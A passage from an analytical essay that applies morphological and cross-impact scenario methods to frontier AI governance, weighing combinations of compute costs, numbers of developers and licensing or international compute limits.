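Developers respond to the same conditions, so their breaches would probably cluster. Suppose each developer has an 11% chance of evading the rule in the one year out of ten when enforcement is weak, and a 1% chance in the other nine, when it is strong. The average is still 2%, but the chance that all fifty developers comply in a given year rises from 36% to about 54%, because breaches are concentrated in the weak years. In a weak year, the regulator should expect five or six breaches. Clustering therefore makes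 a year without breaches more likely, but it also makes the whole system more likely to break down. Imitation could have a similar effect, since a developer that sees a competitor go unpunished has more reason to take the same risk.

The calculation also keeps p at 2% however many developers there are. If the regulator's staff does not grow with the industry, p should rise. The EU AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff, which is more than three per developer if there are eleven developers but fewer than one if there are fifty. However, a regulator that charges for licences can hire more people as applications increase. Data centre operators can also do much of the monitoring, and their number need not grow with the number of developers.

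Larger penalties can partly make up for fewer inspections. For a developer that cares only about money, evasion does not pay if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from evading

If evading the rule saves a developer $20 million and the regulator detects every breach, any fine above $20 million is enough to deter it. If the regulator detects one breach in five, the fine has to exceed $100 million, which a small company may be unable to pay. Prison terms can still deter its managers. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a draft American bill, the Ban Superintelligence Act, that would require permits to work on "advanced" AI and punish the worst offenders with 20 years in prison. It would also ban individual employees from the industry for ten years and give the government full access to laboratories' data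 centres.

### Industries that license many organisations

Banking and aviation regulators license far more organisations than the grid's "many" requires. More than 4,000 American banks have federal deposit insurance, and each needs a charter, which is official permission to operate as a bank. More than 300 airlines belong to the International Air Transport Association, and each needs an operating certificate from its country's authorities. Hardly anyone runs a large bank or airline without a licence, although licensed banks and airlines sometimes break rules.

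One reason is that other organisations check for licences. A bank needs access to payment networks, and an airline needs airports and insurers, which normally won't deal with an unlicensed operator. AI developers also depend on others if they rent chips or sell to large customers. But unlike an airline, a developer can make money without being noticed. If it owns its chips and keeps its model private, perhaps to trade on financial markets or speed up its own research, it can avoid most of these checks.

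Many developers can therefore coexist with effective licensing if someone other than the developer, such as a data centre operator, checks the licence before training begins. That check would be hard to make if developers could train frontier systems on a few chips of their own, but the grid already excludes the pairing of cheap compute with effective licensing. Excluding the pairing of many developers with effective licensing for the same reason would be the double constraint that Ritchey warns against, since developers can also be numerous when compute is expensive.

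### What China's filing system covers

China already reviews AI services from many organisations. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. An application that only calls a model someone else has filed needs a simpler local registration. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

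The authorities have handled a growing number of filings. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 by the end of 2025, including 446 from that year. The monthly average therefore rose from about 37 in 2025 to about 50 in the first ten months of 2026. Officials in Beijing, where companies had filed 216 models by February, cut the average filing time to two months, according to *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Inspection capacity can evidently grow, although faster filing could also mean less thorough checks.

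There are fewer organisations than services. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) counts 33 entries for Tencent and 23 for ByteDance in China's registers, which also cover recommendation algorithms. But even if every organisation had filed 33 generative AI services, the 1,245 services would still come from about 38 organisations.

It is harder to tell how many providers comply. In April 2026 the regulator began a campaign against failure to file, weak content filters, missing labels on AI-generated material and other breaches. In the first phase, it acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). That total does not separate unfiled services from the rest. Huawei's app store now checks for filings, and outside checks of this kind help bank licensing work.

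The system governs public release, not training. Article 2 of the Measures exempts organisations that research, develop and use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so a company can train a frontier model for its own use without filing it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) also describes the Measures as covering public services but not internal research and use.

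*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues more broadly that the Measures establish government oversight of frontier AI development. They do affect training indirectly, because providers must use data from lawful sources and explain those sources to inspectors, and a developer that wants to sell its model in China will probably prepare for the assessment during training. But the Measures set no compute threshold and do not require permission before a training run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) found that few Chinese laws dealt with frontier AI itself. China's experience therefore supports the claim that a state can review releases from dozens of organisations, but it is weak evidence about whether a state can license their training.

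American policy also concentrates on release. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before releasing them (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would also require tests before a company used a model internally, and would let CAISI, the government's testing centre, limit the inputs to frontier development. If those inputs included training compute, the result could resemble the grid's licensing. Most of the bill's measures, however, would take effect only after 18 months.

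### Firms and states

Many developers can be based in very few countries. If the eleven developers counted earlier are all still at the frontier, six are American (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Amazon) and five are Chinese (Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai, Xiaomi and DeepSeek). Eleven counts as "many" in the grid, but an American licensing law would need to cover only six of them. The strict case for excluding A3 with R2 therefore applies only when one state hosts most of the developers and licenses them. "Strained" is the better-supported verdict, but the strict reading is also defensible, so the surviving combinations should be counted both with and without this pair.

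A treaty between two states could in principle cover all eleven developers. It would work only if both states enforced it at home and remained in it, and if no third state hosted a developer that exceeded the cap. Even one such state could undo the treaty, because companies and researchers could move there.

Each developer also has more to gain from breaking a cap than from evading a licence. Under a licensing system, a developer can apply for permission to do a large training run, so evasion mainly saves time and money. Under a cap it has no lawful way to do the run, and a breach could put it ahead of every competitor. If the chance of a breach is 10% per developer per year, the chance that eleven developers all comply for three years is 3%, compared with 53% for two developers. A single breach also matters more under a cap, because the best system in the world would then exceed the limit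 and other developers would have a reason to break it too.

For these reasons the strict reading suits a cap, and A3 with R3 is excluded. But the 10% figure is a guess. If states could monitor large clusters closely enough to reduce it to 0.2%, the chance of three years without a breach would be 94%, and the verdict should change to strained. Monitoring this closely is easier with only a few developers because inspectors could be stationed at every one, so A2 with R3 is compatible.

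Some proposals for international control borrow from nuclear nonproliferation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes two institutions modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The comparison helps in thinking about agreements between states, but inspection may be harder for AI because outsiders cannot see what a data centre's chips are doing. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that meaningful cooperation may become feasible only after serious incidents.

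States may also refuse to cooperate even when cooperation would benefit them all. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, although both would gain more if they cooperated. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of a first strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation on nonproliferation can become possible once the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control. The model has only two players, so it cannot show whether a third state would stay out of their agreement.

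An international limit on training compute is harder to combine with one lasting leader. The leader could not train with more compute than the cap allows, so to stay ahead it would need better methods that competitors could not copy for at least a year. Other states might also try to end its lead. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the United States prepare to copy or steal artificial general intelligence if China builds it first. A government with such plans is unlikely to sign a treaty that protects a rival's lead.

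States might accept a single leader if they shared control of it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also proposes a joint project of governments and companies, led by the United States and its allies. Chip makers could sell the project the most advanced chips first, which might reduce frontier projects from perhaps four to one. China and other states outside the alliance would still need a reason to accept the arrangement, so A1 with R3 is strained.

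### Does licensing make developers few?

In a scenario with few developers and effective licensing, developers may be few for reasons other than licensing, which makes them easy to license. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) attributes the concentration of the market to barriers to entry such as the cost of compute, and these barriers existed without any licensing system.

Alternatively, licensing may itself reduce the number of developers, because the state refuses applications or the cost of complying drives companies away. A scenario like this that starts with eleven frontier developers needs at least one to close, merge or fall more than a year behind. It should also explain who decides which companies stay, since established developers may influence that decision.

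The two scenarios respond differently to later changes. If training becomes cheaper but still takes enough hardware for the state to detect it, the regulator in the first scenario will have new developers to supervise. In the second, the state can keep refusing licences, so the number of developers may stay low. Repealing the law would change the number of developers little in the first scenario but could add many in the second. A consistency matrix rates both scenarios the same because it records only whether the values can coexist, so the writer has to state which one caused the other.

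## Which of the 27 combinations survive

Sixteen of the 27 combinations survive if many developers and effective licensing exclude each other, and 18 survive if that disputed pair is only strained. Eight combinations contain no strained pair. The next table combines the verdicts of the last three sections.

| | A1: one durable leader | A2: a few | A3: many | R1: disclosure only | R2: effective national licensing | R3: effective international limit |
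|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C1: costly to lead and to follow** | Compatible | Compatible | Strained | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
| **C2: costly to lead, cheap to follow** | Strained | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Strained | Strained |
| **C3: cheap to lead** | Excluded | Strained | Compatible | Compatible | Excluded | Excluded |
| **A1: one durable leader** | | | | Compatible | Compatible | Strained |
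| **A2: a few** | | | | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
| **A3: many** | | | | Compatible | Disputed | Excluded |

### Deleting the combinations

Because the exclusions overlap, most of them delete fewer than three new combinations. The order of the steps does not affect the final count.

| Excluded pair | Combinations newly deleted | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| C3 with A1 | 3 | 24 |
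| C3 with R2 | 2 | 22 |
| C3 with R3 | 2 | 20 |
| A3 with R3 | 2 | 18 |
| A3 with R2 (disputed) | 2 | 16 |

Here are the results for all 27 combinations. "Passes" means all three pairs are compatible, and a number shows how many pairs are strained.

| | R1: disclosure only | R2: effective national licensing | R3: effective international limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C1, A1** | Passes | Passes | 1 strained |
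| **C1, A2** | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| **C1, A3** | 1 strained | Disputed (2 strained if kept) | Deleted |
| **C2, A1** | 1 strained | 2 strained | 3 strained |
| **C2, A2** | Passes | 1 strained | 1 strained |
| **C2, A3** | Passes | Disputed (2 strained if kept) | Deleted |
| **C3, A1** | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted |
| **C3, A2** | 1 strained | Deleted | Deleted |
| **C3, A3** | Passes | Deleted | Deleted |

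Three of the survivors show how different the remaining futures are:

- **C1, A2, R2:** A handful of companies train systems that cost a billion dollars or more, and each needs a permit for runs so large that the regulator can easily find them.
- **C3, A3, R1:** Dozens of mid-sized companies train frontier systems of their own, and the law only makes them reveal how they manage the risks.
- **C2, A1, R1:** One company leads for years because it controls almost all advanced chips, although a rival with a tenth of its training compute could match each system within months.

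In half of the 16 surviving combinations, regulation is limited to disclosure. National licensing and the international limit each appear in four, and all eight of those combinations have at most ten frontier developers and a high cost of leading. A ministry that wants a licensing law to last therefore has to consider what it would do if training became cheap, because no surviving combination has both licensing and cheap training.

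The grid keeps 59% of its combinations, far above Ritchey's usual 1% to 10%, mainly because it has so few variables. *Visualizing General Morphological Analysis via Multidimensional Scaling* (Kempf, 2015) describes a model of a group holiday with six variables, such as duration, transport and cost. Excluding 11% of that model's pairs (43 of 397) removes 71% of its combinations, whereas excluding 19% of the grid's pairs removes only 41%.

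### Survivors that depend on one verdict

A single verdict can determine whether several scenarios survive. In Kempf's model, ruling out air travel for trips of less than a day deletes 540 of the 16,200 possible holidays. A verdict affects fewer scenarios in the grid of 27, but the number is still large relative to the 16 that survive.

| Change to one verdict | Survivors | Combinations gained or lost |
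|---|---|---|
| No change | 16 | |
| A3 with R2 becomes strained | 18 | Gains C1-A3-R2 and C2-A3-R2 |
| A3 with R3 becomes strained | 18 | Gains C1-A3-R3 and C2-A3-R3 |
| C3 with A1 becomes strained | 17 | Gains C3-A1-R1 |
| C3 with R2 becomes strained | 17 | Gains C3-A2-R2 |
| C3 with R3 becomes strained | 17 | Gains C3-A2-R3 |
| C2 with A1 becomes excluded | 13 | Loses C2-A1-R1, C2-A1-R2 and C2-A1-R3 |

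The last row has the largest effect, although the exclusions alone don't show this. An analyst who thinks it too far-fetched that a leader could control the world's chips or buy every competitor would exclude C2 with A1, which would remove every scenario of a monopolist with cheap imitators.

Rating the pair A3-R2 as strained instead of excluded adds two combinations, and doing the same for C3-R2 adds one. Making both changes adds four rather than three, because C3-A3-R2 contains both pairs and survives only when neither is excluded.

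Several verdicts can also depend on the same evidence, so the analyst should test changes in the underlying facts as well as in each cell. Better tracking of chips, for example, would make both C3 with R2 and C3 with R3 strained, raising the count to 18.

A client who receives only the number 16 can't see any of this, so the analyst should also hand over a list of the disputable cells and the scenarios that depend on each. The eight combinations without a strained pair deserve more confidence than the rest, because they would survive even if every strained verdict were changed to an exclusion.

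### When three values conflict but no two do

A one- to two-week holiday in an all-inclusive hotel for €250 to €500 per person passes every pairwise check in Kempf's model, but Kempf considers it impossible.

After checking pairs, Kempf had 4,641 possible holidays left. Checking every set of three values would have required 1,958 more judgements, so Kempf checked only the trios of variables that seemed likely to conflict, most of which involved cost. Of the 678 sets of three values this left, Kempf judged 144 inconsistent, which reduced the possible holidays to 1,786. Kempf recommends this extra step only where variables depend on one another in this way, because it takes much more work per deleted combination than checking pairs.

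The grid has only three variables, so checking them three at a time means reading the surviving combinations, at most 18. Those with more than one strained pair need the closest reading, because the pairs' conditions may conflict.

C1-A3-R2 combines expensive frontier systems, more than ten developers and national licensing that works. If the disputed pair is read as strained, this combination has two strained pairs. C1 with A3 requires somebody to pay for all those developers. Governments might do so, because each wants a national champion that can keep up with those of other countries. A3 with R2 requires breaches to stay rare among many developers, so the licensing state must be ready to refuse permits and punish offenders. But the offender may be the champion that the same government pays for, and stopping its training run would give foreign champions an advantage. Each pair passes if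 its own condition is met, but a government would find it very hard to meet both conditions.

The conflict is not absolute, since states license airlines that they own and sometimes ground them. But a state airline is still useful when its unsafe aircraft are grounded, whereas holding back a champion in a race defeats much of the purpose of funding it. The combination is much more believable if investors or wealthy parent companies fund the developers. If the developers take turns on a shared public cluster, licensing may become easier, because the cluster's operator can check each permit before a run starts. C1-A3-R2 should therefore stay on the list under the lenient reading, but with a narrower condition than either pair had separately.

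Four combinations in the grid have several strained pairs. For each one, the analyst should check whether a single world could meet all of the combination's conditions.

| Combination | Conditions to compare | Do they fit together? |
|---|---|---|
| C1-A3-R2 (disputed) | Somebody funds more than ten developers; breaches stay rare among them | Yes, unless the funding comes from governments racing each other |
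| C2-A3-R2 (disputed) | The state detects runs a hundredth the size of the leader's; breaches stay rare among many developers | Yes, since reports from data centres help with both |
| C2-A1-R2 | Something stops every rival in the world; the state detects very small runs | Yes, if the obstacle also works outside the licensing state |
| C2-A1-R3 | Something stops every rival; states slow the spread or improvement of methods; the leader stays ahead without larger runs, and other states accept its lead | Only in a narrow version |

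The conditions of C2-A1-R3 rule out most of the explanations a writer would think of first. A leader under a compute cap would normally stay ahead by using better methods that nobody can copy, but then following would no longer take little compute, and the scenario would belong in C1. Keeping methods secret to protect the cap has the same result. States could instead slow all research on training methods, but that would slow the leader as well.

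One version of this combination still works, and a scenario writer who chooses the combination has to use something close to it. Several states could set up a joint project and direct nearly all advanced chips to it. Rivals would know how to build an equal system with little compute, but they could not get even that much. The states would accept the project's lead because they shared control of it.

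Comparing conditions does not catch every three-way conflict. In the earlier example of three data centres that share a limited electricity supply, every pair was fully compatible, so there were no conditions to compare. Someone therefore still has to read the eight combinations that pass without any strained pair.

### Combinations that occur only in passing

An excluded combination may still exist for a year or two while the world moves from one lasting arrangement to another. The definition of a durable leader already includes a three-year period, but the definitions of the other values do not, so each exclusion needs a stated duration.

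Suppose a new method suddenly cuts the compute needed for frontier training to a low level in a country where licensing works. If outsiders need seven months to reproduce the method, as they did to come close to AlphaFold 2, and three more to train a system, then for about ten months only established developers, whom the regulator already knows, can use it. Low compute needs and effective licensing can therefore coexist for most of a year, so the verdict should be "excluded for longer than about a year".

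The same applies to many developers under an international limit. If each developer has a 10% chance of a breach each year, as guessed earlier, the chance that all eleven comply is 31% over one year but only 3% over three. The pair is therefore a reasonable basis for a scenario set in the year after a treaty takes effect, but a poor one for a scenario set in the 2030s.

The order in which values change determines whether a path passes through an excluded combination. Suppose a path starts at C1-A2-R2, with expensive training and a few licensed developers, and ends at C3-A3-R1, with cheap training, many developers and disclosure rules only. Both combinations survive. If the government replaces licensing with disclosure first, every combination on the way can survive too. If training becomes cheap first, the path enters C3-A2-R2, which the analyst has deleted. A ministry that reads only the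 surviving combinations will have no scenario for the months when its licensing law is about to fail, which may be when it most needs a plan.

The grid has no value for a licensing law that fails because developers widely evade it, which is neither effective licensing nor disclosure only. An analyst who wants to follow such changes needs a fourth regulation value, "licensing on paper". It is compatible with every value of the other two variables, so eight of the nine combinations it adds would survive. The exception combines low compute needs with a durable leader, which contradict each other. The total would be 24 survivors out of 36.

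In the final step of Rhyne's method, people arrange the surviving combinations on a tree whose branches show how one could lead to another over time. Duczynski's group sorted its 403 survivors into 46 clusters, wrote each on a sticky note and moved the notes around a wall until everyone found the order plausible. One branch led to a worse environment and a weaker economy, which the group attributed to continued forest burning in Malaysia and Indonesia. But the tree had no dates and included only survivors, so it could not show a scenario that briefly passes through an excluded combination.

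Cross-impact researchers have studied how scenarios move from one combination to another. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, starts from a combination whose values do not all support one another and repeatedly changes the unsupported ones until nothing more needs to change. The combinations along the way form a "transient". In an example about five people who influence each other's opinions, the opinions settle after five steps. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, measures how far a scenario is from a stable state in each period, so that users can see where a shock has pushed it off balance.

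These steps cannot be converted into months. Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld (2026) object in *Beyond Consistent Scenarios* that the usual procedure moves every variable at the same pace, so the procedure partly determines the order in which they appear to change. A training method might spread in seven months while a treaty takes years. How long a combination stays excluded has to be estimated from facts like these.

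### Where December 2026 fits

Current regulation most closely matches "disclosure only", since none of the rules described earlier requires permission to train. Compute is either C1 or C2, because some evidence puts the cost of following above the grid's one-tenth threshold and some puts it below. It is not C3, since an ordinary mid-sized company could not afford a training run like Grok 4's.

The number of frontier developers depends on how far behind a developer can be and still count. With a limit of 12 months, there are probably eleven, which makes A3 the best match. Losing one would change the match to A2. A limit of five months would exclude Amazon, which is about six months behind, and leave at most ten.

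Time alone could have the same effect. On Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo would pass the 12-month line in June 2027 if the company released nothing better. Unreleased models could also change the count. If the leading laboratories' private models put Amazon and the five Chinese developers more than a year behind, only five frontier developers would remain.

| | A2: a few | A3: many |
|---|---|---|
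| **C1: costly to lead and to follow** | C1-A2-R1: passes | C1-A3-R1: 1 strained |
| **C2: costly to lead, cheap to follow** | C2-A2-R1: passes | C2-A3-R1: passes |

All four combinations that might describe the present survive. The one rated strained requires funding for more than ten expensive developers, which parent companies and investors provide for now. If the matrix had excluded the present, at least one verdict or definition would have been wrong.

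Anyone who prefers a stricter definition of the frontier has to rejudge the pairs as well as recount the developers. Suppose the cutoff for both frontier developers and durable leaders moves from 12 months to four. A leader whose rivals copy each system after nine months would then count as durable, and C2 would become compatible with A1. Licensing under C2 would also become easier, because it would need to cover training runs down to about a fifth of the leader's compute instead of a hundredth.

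We can check only some of the verdicts against present conditions, in which frontier training is expensive and regulation requires only disclosure. None of the five exclusions, counting the disputed one, applies to such a world, so all five are still supported only by the arguments given for them.

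## Cross-impact methods: do the assumptions support each other?

A few developers and effective licensing can coexist, so the consistency matrix marks them as compatible. In cross-impact analysis, the analyst judges how each affects the other. Whether licensing drives developers out is a separate judgement from whether having few developers makes licensing more likely, and the answer to either may be "no effect".

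This test is stricter than the matrix, which left 16 of the grid's 27 combinations, or 18 on the lenient reading of one pair. With the illustrative scores used below, a cross-impact method leaves five.

### Gordon and Hayward's probabilities

*Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) traces cross-impact analysis to a game that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer were designing in 1966 as a promotional gift for Kaiser Aluminum. Each card described a future event and gave its probability. Players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they changed the probabilities of other events, following the instructions on the back of the card.

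Gordon and Hayward turned the game into a computer program in 1968. The program picked an event at random, used a random number to decide whether it happened, adjusted the probabilities of the remaining events, and continued until it had decided them all. It repeated this process a thousand times, and the share of runs in which an event happened became its revised probability.

Schindler (1979), in *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, gives the formula for the adjustment. If P is the probability of the affected event, it can be written as

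new probability = P ± s × (T − t) ÷ T × P × (1 − P)

The sign is plus if the first event promotes the second and minus if it hinders the second. The strength s lies between 0 and 1, t is the number of years until the first event happens, and T is the number of years the forecast covers. Suppose a forecaster gives a durable monopoly a 50% chance over five years, but cheap copying arrives after one year and hinders the monopoly with a strength of 0.8. The monopoly's probability falls by 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.16, from 50% to 34%.

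Even at full strength and with no delay, the probability would fall only to 25%. The formula therefore cannot represent the judgement that cheap copying makes a monopoly impossible or nearly impossible. Gordon and Hayward had chosen it partly for convenience and did not insist on it. Selwyn Enzer, another early developer of the method, replaced it with a rule that multiplies the odds, P ÷ (1 − P), by a fixed factor. A factor of 1/9 lowers the probability of a monopoly from 50% to 10%, and a factor of 1/99 lowers it to 1%.

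### What two probabilities imply

Some contradictions appear before anyone estimates an influence, because the probabilities of two events limit how rarely they can occur together. For any events A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The left side cannot be more than 1, so

P(A and B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1

Suppose a forecaster gives cheap copying a 60% chance and a durable monopoly a 50% chance. Out of 100 imagined futures, 60 have cheap copying and 50 have the monopoly. That adds up to 110, so at least ten futures must have both, and the combination has a probability of at least 10%. A forecaster who considers the combination impossible has to lower one or both probabilities until they add up to 100% or less.

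Both probabilities have to refer to the same period. A forecaster can consistently expect cheap copying in 2028 and a monopoly from 2032, because copying may have become expensive by then.

The same reasoning limits conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one event if another happens. Of the 60 futures with cheap copying, at least 10 and at most 50 also have a monopoly, so the probability of a monopoly given cheap copying must be between 17% and 83%. Gordon uses the same figures for two unnamed events, and recommends that experts whose answers fall outside the limits decide for themselves which of their estimates to change.

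An answer within the limits can still have strange consequences. The forecaster's estimates also have to satisfy

P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + (1 − P(A)) × P(B given not A)

If the forecaster gives a monopoly a 20% chance given cheap copying, the first term is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The second term must be the remaining 0.38, so the chance of a monopoly without cheap copying must be 0.38 ÷ 0.4, or 95%. A forecaster who finds that implausible has to revise at least one of the three estimates.

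These checks are useful mainly when the probabilities are high. In an example about the chemical industry, Gordon gives one event a 15% chance and another a 20% chance. The probability of the second event given the first can then be anything from 0% to 100%, and the probability of the first given the second can be anything from 0% to 75%, so a mistaken estimate will rarely fail the check.

The probability that three events all happen is at least the sum of their probabilities minus 2. Someone who gives 80% each to expensive training, few developers and light regulation must therefore give at least 40% to all three together. That person's set of scenarios should probably include this combination.

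### The trouble with asking experts for probabilities

The method requires experts to estimate many conditional probabilities, 90 for ten events and 1,560 for forty. Gordon warns that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". The method also assumes that experts judge conditional probabilities better than simple ones, which Gordon calls unproved.

Experts may misunderstand questions about conditional probability. Schindler cites Mitchell and Tydeman, two critics of the early methods, who found that these questions often confused respondents. Many took "the probability of B given A" to mean the probability that B happens if A happens first. But a conditional probability can also reflect what we can infer about B from A. If we learned that fifty companies were training frontier systems, we would think it more likely that training had become cheap, even if the companies hadn't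 made it cheap.

For ordinary conditional probabilities, P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(B) × P(A given B), so an analyst can calculate half of the table from the other half. But if the respondents had a sequence of events in mind, the two sides can differ, and a computer that adjusts their answers to fit the equation may replace sensible judgements with wrong ones.

The initial probabilities are also ambiguous. An expert who gives a durable monopoly a 50% chance has probably already considered that copying might be cheap. If the program then lowers the 50% because copying turns out to be cheap, it partly counts the same influence twice. Asking experts to imagine each event in isolation avoids this, but few people can say how likely a monopoly would be in a world where nothing else happens.

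Some of the events in AI scenarios also have no precedent. No forecaster has a track record on international limits on training compute, because no such limit has existed. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, still see a use for cross-impact analysis at companies that want to build human-level AI, because it accounts for interactions between events. But they only "encourage" it, while strongly recommending the Delphi technique, a structured way to collect and combine experts' forecasts.

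### Cross-impact balance

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle's cross-impact balance uses rough scores instead of probabilities. In *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, Weimer-Jehle (2023) dates the method to a 2001 study of Europe's electricity markets and recommends it for problems that are too complex to think through unaided but that experts understand mainly in qualitative terms. Ten factors can influence one another in 90 ways, and about 45 of these usually matter, which is more than anyone can keep in mind while writing a scenario. Researchers typically apply the method to energy, climate and sustainability, according to *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, the page of ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart research group that maintains it.

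Experts score how each value of a variable affects each value of the others, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes), with 0 for no direct effect. They score direct effects only, since the calculation takes care of indirect ones. The analyst then checks a combination in three steps:

1. Mark the row of scores that belongs to each value in the combination.
2. Add up the marked rows, column by column. The sums for all the values of one variable are its "impact balance".
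3. Look at each variable in turn. If another value has a higher sum than the one in the combination, the combination is inconsistent.

In symbols, let zᵢ be the value that variable i takes in the combination, and let Cᵢⱼ(k, l) be the score for the effect of value k of variable i on value l of variable j. The combination is consistent if

Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

for every variable j and every value l that j could take instead. Because of the "≥" sign, a value that ties for the highest sum passes.

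The earlier example of five people who influence one another's opinions shows how strict this is. Each person can agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Weimer-Jehle begins with one in which Tom is indifferent, Nancy and Max disagree, and Ray and Helen agree. Tom thinks highly of Helen, so her agreement adds 3 to his total for agreeing, while Max's disagreement subtracts 2. The resulting +1 is higher than Tom's total of 0 for indifference, so his indifference is inconsistent. Nancy's disagreement is inconsistent for a similar reason.

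Only two of the 243 combinations are consistent. In one, everybody is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree and the other three disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly. Someone reading the scores one at a time would be unlikely to notice this.

An analyst can multiply all the scores by the same positive number, or add the same amount to every score in a group (one value's effects on the values of one other variable), without changing the result. The experts therefore don't have to say what a 2 means in absolute terms, but they do have to accept that one effect of 2 balances two effects of 1, because the method adds effects together. By convention, the scores in each group add up to zero, so promoting one value means hindering its alternatives.

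### Scoring the grid

The scores in the next table are illustrative and don't come from a published study. Each row shows how one value affects the values in the column headings.

| | A1: one durable leader | A2: a few | A3: many | R1: disclosure only | R2: national licensing | R3: international limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C1: costly to lead and to follow** | +1 | +1 | −2 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
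| **C2: costly to lead, cheap to follow** | −2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **C3: cheap to lead** | −3 | 0 | +3 | +3 | −1 | −2 |
| **A1: one durable leader** | | | | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| **A2: a few** | | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **A3: many** | | | | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| **R1: disclosure only** | −1 | 0 | +1 | | | |
| **R2: national licensing** | +1 | +1 | −2 | | | |
| **R3: international limit** | 0 | +2 | −2 | | | |

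Most of the scores follow from arguments in the earlier sections. For example, large training runs are easy to find, so the C1 row has positive scores for licensing and for an international limit.

No other factor in the table affects compute needs. This is a simplification, since many developers working on the problem would probably find methods that need less compute, and a cap on training runs might give them more reason to look. Without such effects, the three compute values each sum to zero in every combination, so they always tie and compute always passes. Compute is therefore an outside condition that the number of developers and regulation adjust to.

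The full balance for C1-A2-R1, in which a few developers train expensive systems under disclosure rules, looks like this:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of C1 | +1 | +1 | −2 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| Effect of A2 | | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of R1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | | | |
| **Balance** | **0** | **+1** | **−1** | **−2** | **+1** | **+1** |

Among the developer values, A2 ("a few") has the highest sum, so it passes. Among the regulation values, R1 (disclosure) has −2, while R2 and R3 both have +1. Disclosure is three points below the highest sum, so the combination is inconsistent.

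Repeating this for all 27 combinations leaves five. The margin is the distance between the chosen value and its best alternative.

| Consistent combination | Balance for A1, A2, A3 | Margin | Balance for R1, R2, R3 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1-A1-R2 | +2, +2, −4 | 0 | −2, +2, 0 | 2 |
| C1-A2-R2 | +2, +2, −4 | 0 | −2, +1, +1 | 0 |
| C1-A2-R3 | +1, +3, −4 | 2 | −2, +1, +1 | 0 |
| C2-A3-R1 | −3, +1, +2 | 1 | +3, −1, −2 | 4 |
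| C3-A3-R1 | −4, 0, +4 | 4 | +5, −2, −3 | 7 |

Each of the three combinations with expensive training depends on a tie. If a tie counted as a failure for developers and regulation, only the two combinations with many developers and disclosure rules would remain. C3-A3-R1 is the most secure because changing any single score by one or two points would not remove it.

All five are among the eight combinations that passed the consistency matrix without a strained pair. The other three, C1-A1-R1, C1-A2-R1 and C2-A2-R1, all combine disclosure rules with at most ten developers. They contain no contradictions, but under these scores at least one value in each would tend to change.

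Cross-impact balance cannot replace the matrix, however. A score of −3 strongly discourages a value but does not rule it out, and two scores of +2 outweigh it. With more variables, a combination could therefore count as consistent even though two of its values contradict each other by definition. The analyst should delete the excluded pairs before scoring the rest.

### Following a combination until it settles

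An analyst can also use an inconsistent combination as the starting point for the stepwise procedure described earlier, which Weimer-Jehle calls succession. Each step replaces every unsupported value with the one that has the highest sum.

Suppose training is expensive and there are a few licensed developers (C1-A2-R2). A new technique then makes it cheap to follow the leaders, which changes the combination to C2-A2-R2. "A few" still has the highest sum for developers, but disclosure now scores higher than licensing (+1 to 0) because a state has to find much smaller training runs. This changes the combination to C2-A2-R1. Without licensing to hold newcomers back, "many" scores higher than "a few" (+2 to +1), and the process ends at C2-A3-R1, as it does from all nine combinations with C2.

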